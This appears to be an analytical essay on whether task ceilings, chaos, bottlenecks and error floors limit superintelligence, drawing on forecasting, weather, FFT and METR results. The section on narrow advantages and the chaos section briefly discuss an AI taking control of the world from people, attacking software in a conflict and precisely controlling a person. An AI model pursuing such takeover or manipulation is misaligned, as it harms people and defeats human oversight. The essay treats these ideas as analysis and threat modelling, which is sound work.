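The organisers scored predictions with R², the share of the squared error that a model removes compared with predicting the average for everyone, so a perfect model scores 1. Among 160 teams, the best results were about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Simple models with only four variables did almost as well. The teams' predictions were also closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, so a better method would probably not have helped much with the same data.

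But the competition can't show how predictable lives are in general. The teams could learn from the outcomes of only about 2,100 families, very few for 13,000 variables. A larger sample might have revealed patterns the teams couldn't find. The survey also left out much that matters to a child, and answers given at age nine couldn't cover the next six years.

In a follow-up, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had failed. They distinguished errors caused by learning from limited data from errors that would remain however many families took part. The second kind includes errors caused by events after the last survey and by circumstances the survey never recorded. They concluded that many life outcomes should be hard to predict even with complex algorithms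 and large data sets.

Richer data could still lower the error floor. For example, a survey at age 14 would capture many events that can't be predicted from a survey at age nine. But an AI system with the original data may do little better than a four-variable formula, and more training compute would not change that.

### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

In 1969, Edward Lorenz argued that small errors in the description of today's weather grow until they ruin the forecast, and that better measurements can delay this only up to a limit. The usual estimate of that limit is about two weeks.

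Lorenz's argument for a fixed limit depends on small disturbances growing faster than large ones. If errors always doubled at the same speed, each halving of the initial error would add the same extra time to the forecast, and there would be no fixed limit. But if the first halving adds two days, the second adds one day, and each later halving adds half as much as the one before, the total gain always stays below four days.

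Vonich and Hakim (2025) questioned this limit in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. For each forecast in 2020, they adjusted the starting conditions slightly until GraphCast's prediction matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. This reduced the ten-day forecast error by 86% on average, and the forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days.

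Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments used the later weather. The experiment tests only whether suitable starting conditions exist. It also can't fully separate better starting conditions from changes that happen to cancel GraphCast's own mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its forecasts improved by at most 21%, four days ahead, so much of the gain was specific to GraphCast.

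Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, found that Pangu-Weather does not reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors. An AI model that lacks this growth could make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. If GraphCast has the same weakness, its 30-day forecasts are weak evidence of how far ahead the weather can be predicted.

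The two-week figure is therefore an estimate that depends on how quickly small errors grow in the real atmosphere. It has a better basis than a record of human failures because it comes from a physical mechanism that researchers can simulate and measure, but it has not been proven. It applies only to predicting the weather on a particular day. Forecasters can still say that next July will probably be warmer than next January, and they can sometimes predict an unusually wet season months ahead.

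### A limit that gave way and one that can't

The discrete Fourier transform shows that a limit can seem secure for decades without being real. It converts a series of n measurements, such as samples of a sound, into the strengths of the frequencies they contain. Phones, medical scanners and many other devices rely on it. Calculating it directly takes about n² steps. The fast Fourier transform, which became widely known in 1965, takes about n log n, and many researchers came to believe that nobody could do fundamentally better.

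In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm with very slightly fewer steps, which Aaronson (2026) discusses in *The Mathocalypse*. A much larger improvement followed in November. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...*, describes a method that takes about n times the square root of log n operations. For a million measurements, ignoring constant factors, the methods compare as follows:

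| Method | Growth in operations | Operations for a million measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | n² | 1 trillion |
| Fast Fourier transform | n log n | 20 million |
| OpenAI's method | n √(log n) | 4.5 million |

These figures show only how the methods scale. The constant factors could make the new method slower than the old one at any practical size.

OpenAI also proved that no method can use substantially fewer operations in the standard linear-circuit model, where each operation adds multiples of numbers that the circuit already has. A computer has checked the proof, which covers even circuits that nobody has thought of. For about sixty years before the proof, the main reason to regard n log n as the limit for such circuits was that many capable people had failed to beat it.

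The proof of this limit covers only the linear-circuit model, so the limit may not hold for methods that use other kinds of operation.

### Known, estimated and assumed ceilings

The limits of some of these fields are better known than others. A proof or a complete solution of a game can establish a ceiling without reference to human performance. Other ceilings are estimated from a reason why some error must remain, such as the growth of small disturbances in the atmosphere, and the estimate is less certain if that reason is incomplete. In the remaining fields, people assume there is a ceiling mainly because the best performers have stopped improving.

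| Task | Main evidence for a ceiling | Status of the ceiling | Best AI compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier transform in linear circuits | Mathematical proof | Known | Beat a human record from 1965 |
| Weather on a particular day | Growth of small errors | Estimated at about two weeks, but disputed | Not compared here |
| Life outcomes from the Fragile Families data | Similar results from 160 teams | Roughly estimated for these data | Little better than a four-variable formula |
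| Geopolitical forecasting | Close scores among people, markets and AI | Mostly assumed | About equal to the best teams |
| Persuasion on policy, in writing | Plateau of skilled people | Assumed, and wrong | Clearly ahead of elite debaters |
| Persuasion against self-interest | Judgement about human behaviour | Assumed | Largely untested |
| Diagnosis of difficult simulated cases | Performance of generalist doctors | Never established | More than twice as accurate |

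Narayanan and Kapoor are right that error has a high floor on some tasks, and predicting outcomes in the Fragile Families data is probably one of them. Their claim that trained people are near those floors is harder to defend. It remains plausible for short-term geopolitical forecasts, but the results on written persuasion and diagnosis show that people can perform far below what is possible even with years of training and strong incentives.

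## Do task ceilings limit superintelligence?

A task ceiling limits how good an answer can be, but not how fast a system produces it, how much it costs or how many copies of the system work at once. Ceilings could therefore restrict one form of superintelligence and hardly affect the others.

### Speed, numbers and quality

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds into a group that far outperforms any existing one. A quality superintelligence is about as fast as a human mind but vastly smarter. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman compare speed superintelligence to a faster processor and collective superintelligence to many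 processors working in parallel. They consider quality superintelligence poorly defined.

An AI system that has reached the ceiling on a task's accuracy can still get faster. Suppose a radiologist and an AI system both diagnose X-rays as accurately as the images allow. The AI system might still read as many images in a day as the radiologist reads in a career. Speed helps less when the work involves waiting, for example to see whether a drug has worked.

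Many copies can also do more work than one, but they can't raise the ceiling on a single decision. If a thousand copies of the best classifier see a blood-test reading of 1.5, they all answer "ill", and they are all wrong about the same 27% of people. Groups also have trouble combining what their members know. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, gives an example in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, won a game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum. But copies of an AI system could exchange information much faster than those players did.

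A task's ceiling directly limits only the quality of answers. If people already perform at the ceiling, no system can give better answers. But superintelligence requires a large lead on nearly all important cognitive tasks, so a few tasks with low ceilings don't rule it out. Low ceilings would rule it out only if they were common or affected the abilities that matter most.

### Long-term strategy

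Barak and Edelman argue that intelligence brings the least advantage in the long-term planning of companies and countries:

1. The further ahead people plan, the less predictable the results become, until a sophisticated forecast is no better than a rule of thumb.
2. Extra intelligence therefore adds little to long-term strategy.
3. It adds much more to short-term work such as engineering, but people can use AI for that work too.
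4. So an AI system with long-term goals would have no decisive advantage over people who use AI for short-term work.

They imagine a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a company run entirely by AI. They think replacing the engineers with AI would help a company much more than replacing the chief executive.

Barak and Edelman's evidence includes Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2 above, yet the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If intelligence were what mattered most in running a large company, Barak and Edelman would expect chief executives to come from the top 0.1% of scores.

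In the same data, chief executives of larger companies had higher scores, which suggests that intelligence does help. Differences between people are also a weak guide to what a very different system could do. No chief executive can read every document a company produces, so the Swedish scores can't show how much doing so would help.

A good strategist also doesn't have to predict the next ten years. Suppose two companies of the same size revise their plans every week, and one grows 0.1% more per week because its decisions are slightly better. After ten years it will be about 68% larger than the other, although neither could have predicted the market that far ahead.

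Barak and Edelman could reply that the human chief executive would also have AI advice every week. That reply works as long as the human still contributes something. In chess, teams of people and engines used to beat engines alone. Barak and Edelman note that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since engines became much stronger, presumably because the humans would add nothing. Their argument therefore depends on whether humans will also stop contributing in management.

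They also point out that long plans are hard to learn from experience. If each step of a plan has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, a random 50-step plan succeeds about once in 200 attempts, so a system rewarded only at the end has little to learn from. This makes training slow and expensive, but it doesn't limit how good a plan can be.

### Chaos

A more general argument for low ceilings comes from physics. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, consider a system with unlimited intelligence that still has to obey physical laws. Their argument runs as follows:

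1. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially.
2. Some uncertainty always remains, because no instrument is perfect and quantum physics rules out exact knowledge of atoms.
3. After a limited time, even unlimited intelligence can't reliably predict what such a system will do.
4. Some systems that people care about are chaotic, possibly including parts of the human brain.
5. So even a superintelligence would be poor at predicting these systems, and at skills that depend on such predictions.

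One such skill might be controlling a person precisely over a long period.

Better measurement helps, but with steeply diminishing returns. If the uncertainty doubles at a constant rate, a forecast remains useful for

time = doubling time × log₂(largest acceptable error / initial error)

If measurement errors double every day, making the measurements a thousand times more accurate extends the forecast by ten days, and making them a million times more accurate extends it by twenty.

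The first three steps are well established. The fourth is uncertain for the brain. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically in some circumstances and regularly in others. Nobody knows how much this chaos affects what people do. Even if a system is chaotic, its averages may be predictable. An insurer can estimate how many drivers will crash next year without knowing which ones. Heninger and Johnson themselves think there is still ample room to exceed human performance on many tasks.

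Chaos limits long-range prediction more than it limits the ability to get results, because an unpredictable system can still be controllable. Nobody can predict which way a broom balanced on a hand will lean in ten seconds, but a person can keep it upright with constant small corrections. Persuasion is similar, because a persuader can respond to each objection as it comes up. In the LessWrong discussion *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one commenter also argues that a capable planner would choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable events.

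### Bottlenecks outside the mind

François Chollet, an AI researcher known for creating the programming library Keras, makes a different argument in the 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design still better ones, until they far surpass people. MIRI's reply quotes Chollet's argument at length:

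1. What a mind can achieve depends on its body, surroundings, education and tools as well as on its brain.
2. If one part of this system improves, the other parts hold it back.
3. This already happens to people, because those with exceptional IQs don't have equally exceptional achievements.
4. So better artificial brains would not cause an explosion, because other bottlenecks would slow progress.

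MIRI answers that human brains are all very similar, so differences between people reveal little about much better minds. The smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but that didn't mean humans couldn't. MIRI also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after three days of playing against itself. However, Go unusually favours a fast learner because a computer can simulate the whole game, so the program never had to wait for an experiment or a delivery.

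A standard formula from computing shows how much bottlenecks matter:

overall speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

Here w is the share of the work that continues at the old speed, and s is the speed-up of the rest. MIRI guesses that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster might speed up progress about 50 times, and that computers a thousand times faster would speed it up at most five times. These guesses imply values of w of about 2% and 20%. With w at 2%, even infinitely fast thinking could not speed up progress much more than 50 times, so MIRI's own estimate includes a bottleneck. But at 50 times the speed, a century of progress would take two years. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the size of w.

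Recent evidence rules out only the strongest bottlenecks. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, investigated how much AI speeds up research at the AI company Anthropic. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR found AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. The public can't check much of the evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains.

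In the formula, a doubling means that w is at most one half. Davidson (2026) draws a similar conclusion in *Updates from METR report*. A doubling contradicts the view that extra research labour is almost useless without more computers, but a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow progress later.

### Hard problems and small advantages

Some critics argue that mathematics limits how much an AI system can achieve. For many problems, the computation required grows so fast with problem size that even a far more powerful system could solve only slightly larger ones. If the work doubles with each added item, a system with a million times as much compute can handle only about 20 more items. The critics conclude that superhuman AI would gain only slightly larger rewards than people do and have little effect on the world.

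*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, disputes almost every step of this argument. The steep growth usually applies to finding the exact best answer in the worst case, and an approximate answer is often enough. For example, the travelling salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities, is extremely hard in theory, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible.

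The essay also discusses a calculation by the writer Ramez Naam, which assumes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. Under that assumption, a system twice as intelligent as its designers could design one only √2 (about 1.4) times as intelligent as they are, or about 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern objects that the system could get 100% by copying itself. With more computers, it could also spend more effort on the next design.

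One reply in the discussion *Complexity no bar to AI* is that theoretical difficulty is still a decent guide to practical difficulty. For example, sorting a list is easy in both theory and practice, while simulating quantum systems is hard in both. Noisy parity supports this, since it has no known shortcut even though the data determine the answer. But people find such problems hard too, so these problems don't prevent AI from surpassing people.

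Small advantages can also have large effects. Suppose one player wins each game with a probability of 55%, there are no draws, and neither player can ever do better:

| Number of games | Chance that the better player wins most of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% |

An investor who makes thousands of independent trades is in a similar position. Overall success can therefore be nearly certain even when the ceiling on each decision is low. Repetition doesn't help in a contest that happens only once, such as an election.

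A system can also become more useful after its accuracy stops improving, by becoming cheaper and faster. Gwern notes that producing a Go champion takes millions of young players and at least 15 years of training, while a computer can copy a Go program in moments. If every smartphone could run a mind only as capable as a person's, society would still change radically.

Breadth is another advantage that doesn't depend on exceeding anyone's accuracy. A model that only matched the best specialist in each of 50 fields would have a range of expertise that no single person could have, and it could notice connections that specialists would miss.

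### When a narrow advantage is enough

A system may not need to be better than people at everything to defeat them. The LessWrong essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* illustrates this with positions called fortresses, where one side has fewer pieces but the other can't break through. A beginner can see that such a game will be a draw, while Stockfish may rate the side with more pieces as winning. Stockfish still beats every human player. The essay concludes that an AI system could take control of the world from people despite obvious weaknesses.

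A weakness may hardly matter if it seldom comes up. A commenter explains that Stockfish's developers have put little effort into fortresses because these positions are rare and because detecting them has not added enough strength to justify the extra complexity.

Weaknesses matter more when an opponent can find and exploit them, as the attacks on superhuman Go programs showed. People in conflict with an AI system could move the contest to tasks where it is weak, or cut off its access to computers. The AI system could choose to compete where it is strong, for example by attacking software. A narrow advantage is enough to win only if it covers the tasks that decide the outcome and the other side can't avoid those tasks.

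### Reliability over many steps

Most important projects consist of many steps, so a small gain in accuracy can matter much more than it seems to on a test of single questions. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its mistakes are independent, and any mistake ruins the project. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. The number of steps that gives an even chance of success is

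n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Reliability per step | Steps for a 50% chance of success | Steps for a 90% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

The increase from 99.9% to 99.99% is only 0.09 percentage points, too small to detect on a test of 1,000 questions. But it allows the model to complete projects ten times as long.

An error floor also matters more in long projects. The next table applies the formula to the worked example with a 2% floor, and to the same curve without a floor:

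| Training compute | Steps for a 50% chance, with a 2% floor | Steps for a 50% chance, without a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 10 | 11 | 17 |
| 100 | 17 | 34 |
| 1,000 | 23 | 69 |
| 10,000 | 27 | 138 |

Without the floor, each tenfold increase in compute doubles the length of project the model can complete. The floor limits the model to projects of at most 34 steps, however much compute goes into training. A superintelligence that had to complete projects of thousands of steps would need either a floor very close to zero or a way to notice and fix its mistakes.

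### Experiments with long tasks

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested how long language models can follow a simple plan. Each model received a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model was given one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, so any failure came from carrying out the steps.

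The team tested seven models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best model's chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, and the benefit of size showed no sign of shrinking. But the team had at most four sizes from each family of models, which was too few to fit a scaling law.

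The models also became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. When they corrected all the earlier answers, larger models were still accurate at turn 100. When they inserted mistakes, accuracy fell, even for models with more than 200 billion parameters. The models seemed to continue the pattern of errors in the record. Thinking models, which reason in writing before they answer, did not have this problem.

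In another test, each model received many words at once and had to return the correct total at least 80% of the time. The last column below gives the reliability per step that this would require if mistakes were independent:

| Model | Longest task (steps) | Implied reliability per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

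GPT-5 managed a task 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro did, although their implied reliability differed by less than 0.2 percentage points. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. A short computer program could also do this task perfectly, so the results are most relevant to work that a model can't hand over to ordinary software. Sinha and colleagues consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world projects.

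### Correlated errors and self-correction

Real mistakes are rarely independent. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on half of all projects and gets 2% of the steps wrong on the other half. It gets 99% of steps right on average and completes about 50% of 693-step projects. If its mistakes were independent, it would complete only 0.1% of them. A formula that assumes independence can therefore badly underestimate how often a model completes long projects. But repeated attempts help less when mistakes are correlated, because the model may fail on the same projects each time.

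The tendency of mistakes to cause more mistakes matters only if the first one doesn't ruin the project. If the model could still recover from it, the mistakes that follow may make recovery impossible.

Correcting mistakes can lengthen the projects a model can complete as much as making fewer mistakes does. If a model gets 1% of its steps wrong but repairs 90% of those mistakes before they do harm, only 0.1% of its steps remain wrong. The longest project it has an even chance of completing then grows from 69 steps to 693. Sinha and colleagues found that asking a model to check its own answers did not fully solve the problem. An outside check, such as testing whether a program runs, can catch mistakes that the model would overlook.

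Some mistakes are impossible to undo, such as sending a confidential message to the wrong person. Others may escape every check. If one step in 1,000 contains a mistake of either kind, even correcting every other mistake can't raise the limit above 693 steps.

### Time horizons on software tasks

METR measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete by how long those tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a ten-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes people ten hours.

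In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. Progress is therefore not saturating, at least on these tasks, most of which involve software.

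The horizon can grow rapidly without rapid growth in accuracy. Suppose each minute of human work counts as one step and mistakes are independent. A horizon of one hour then corresponds to 98.9% accuracy per step, and a horizon of 27 hours to 99.96%. The model's accuracy per step would seem close to its ceiling throughout.

A test can stop measuring progress even if models keep improving. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model had solved most of the test, leaving few tasks to measure its limits. METR has since added longer tasks. In January, Cotra had predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March this seemed much too low. The later figure of 27 hours is close to the original prediction,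 although it comes from a different set of tasks.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent analysis, recalculated the trend with more allowance for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a consistent error in the human times could make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The analysis couldn't test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time.

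### Mathematics and research judgement

Mathematics also shows no sign of saturation. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a proof obtained with Anthropic's model Claude and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. With this checking, a model can try many uncertain steps and keep only those that work. There is no known limit to the theorems a system could prove.

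Progress is less clear where nobody can check the answer automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI also gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

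Research judgement is especially hard to test. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers rate proposals for AI safety research and selected 92 pairs in which the researchers clearly preferred one proposal. Models then chose the better proposal in each pair. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for random choice and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. In November 2026, Sarah Wang reported a rerun in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance and two other newer models scored near chance (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*).

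These scores are not evidence of a task ceiling, because people do better with the same proposals. The lower scores in the rerun may also be partly due to chance, since a score of 60% on 92 pairs has a 95% margin of error of about ten percentage points. Even a perfect score would not show superhuman judgement. If a model recognised a good idea that the researchers had underrated, the test would mark its answer wrong.

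Models do much better at designing experiments for a problem that someone else has chosen. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model decided which experiments to run, and a separate AI system, the same one for every model, wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's result at about a thirtieth of the cost. The expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much compute for experiments, with a margin from 1.15 to 4.37.

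Models seem strongest in research when they can try something and measure whether it worked. They get much less feedback when choosing a worthwhile problem, which may explain their weak results on TASTE and suggests that better training could improve those results.

The measure also affects how fast progress on open-ended work appears to be, and whether it seems to be speeding up or levelling off. Since December 2025, the leading models' efficiency on TasteVal, measured by the compute they need for experiments, has doubled about every three months. Their final performance has doubled about every 14.6 months, and that trend has not changed.

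### Training compute or better methods?

Longer time horizons don't by themselves show that more training compute still helps, because developers have also improved their data, training methods and tools. The LessWrong analysis *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* compared METR's early horizons with estimates of training compute. Ten times as much compute was associated with a horizon about five times as long, or 3.2 times as long when the analysis included only four GPT models.

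Even these figures include the effect of better methods, because models with more compute were usually newer. For example, Qwen2 72B had a much longer horizon than GPT-3.5 despite using about the same training compute. Release date predicted the horizon better than compute did.

A rough calculation suggests that compute can't explain all of the recent growth in horizons. Training compute for leading models has grown about fivefold a year. That would lengthen horizons about threefold a year under the fit to all the models, or about 2.3-fold under the fit to GPT models. METR's latest estimate is that horizons are growing about tenfold a year. Even if compute caused the whole effect in the first fit, something else would have to account for another factor of about three each year. The calculation is rough because the fits come from older models and many developers don't publish how much compute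 they use.

Reinforcement learning probably explains part of the difference. Developers once spent little compute on it, so they could increase its share quickly without increasing total compute as much. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of an earlier METR update, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of total compute. METR's November estimate of about tenfold a year shows no slowdown yet.

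The effects of compute and methods are also hard to separate because some methods work only in large models. Davidson notes that progress in methods might slow considerably if training compute stopped growing. When AI systems do research, compute spent on today's models can also help find better methods for the next ones. More compute can therefore keep improving performance on open-ended work indirectly, even if repeating today's training on a larger scale would bring little gain.
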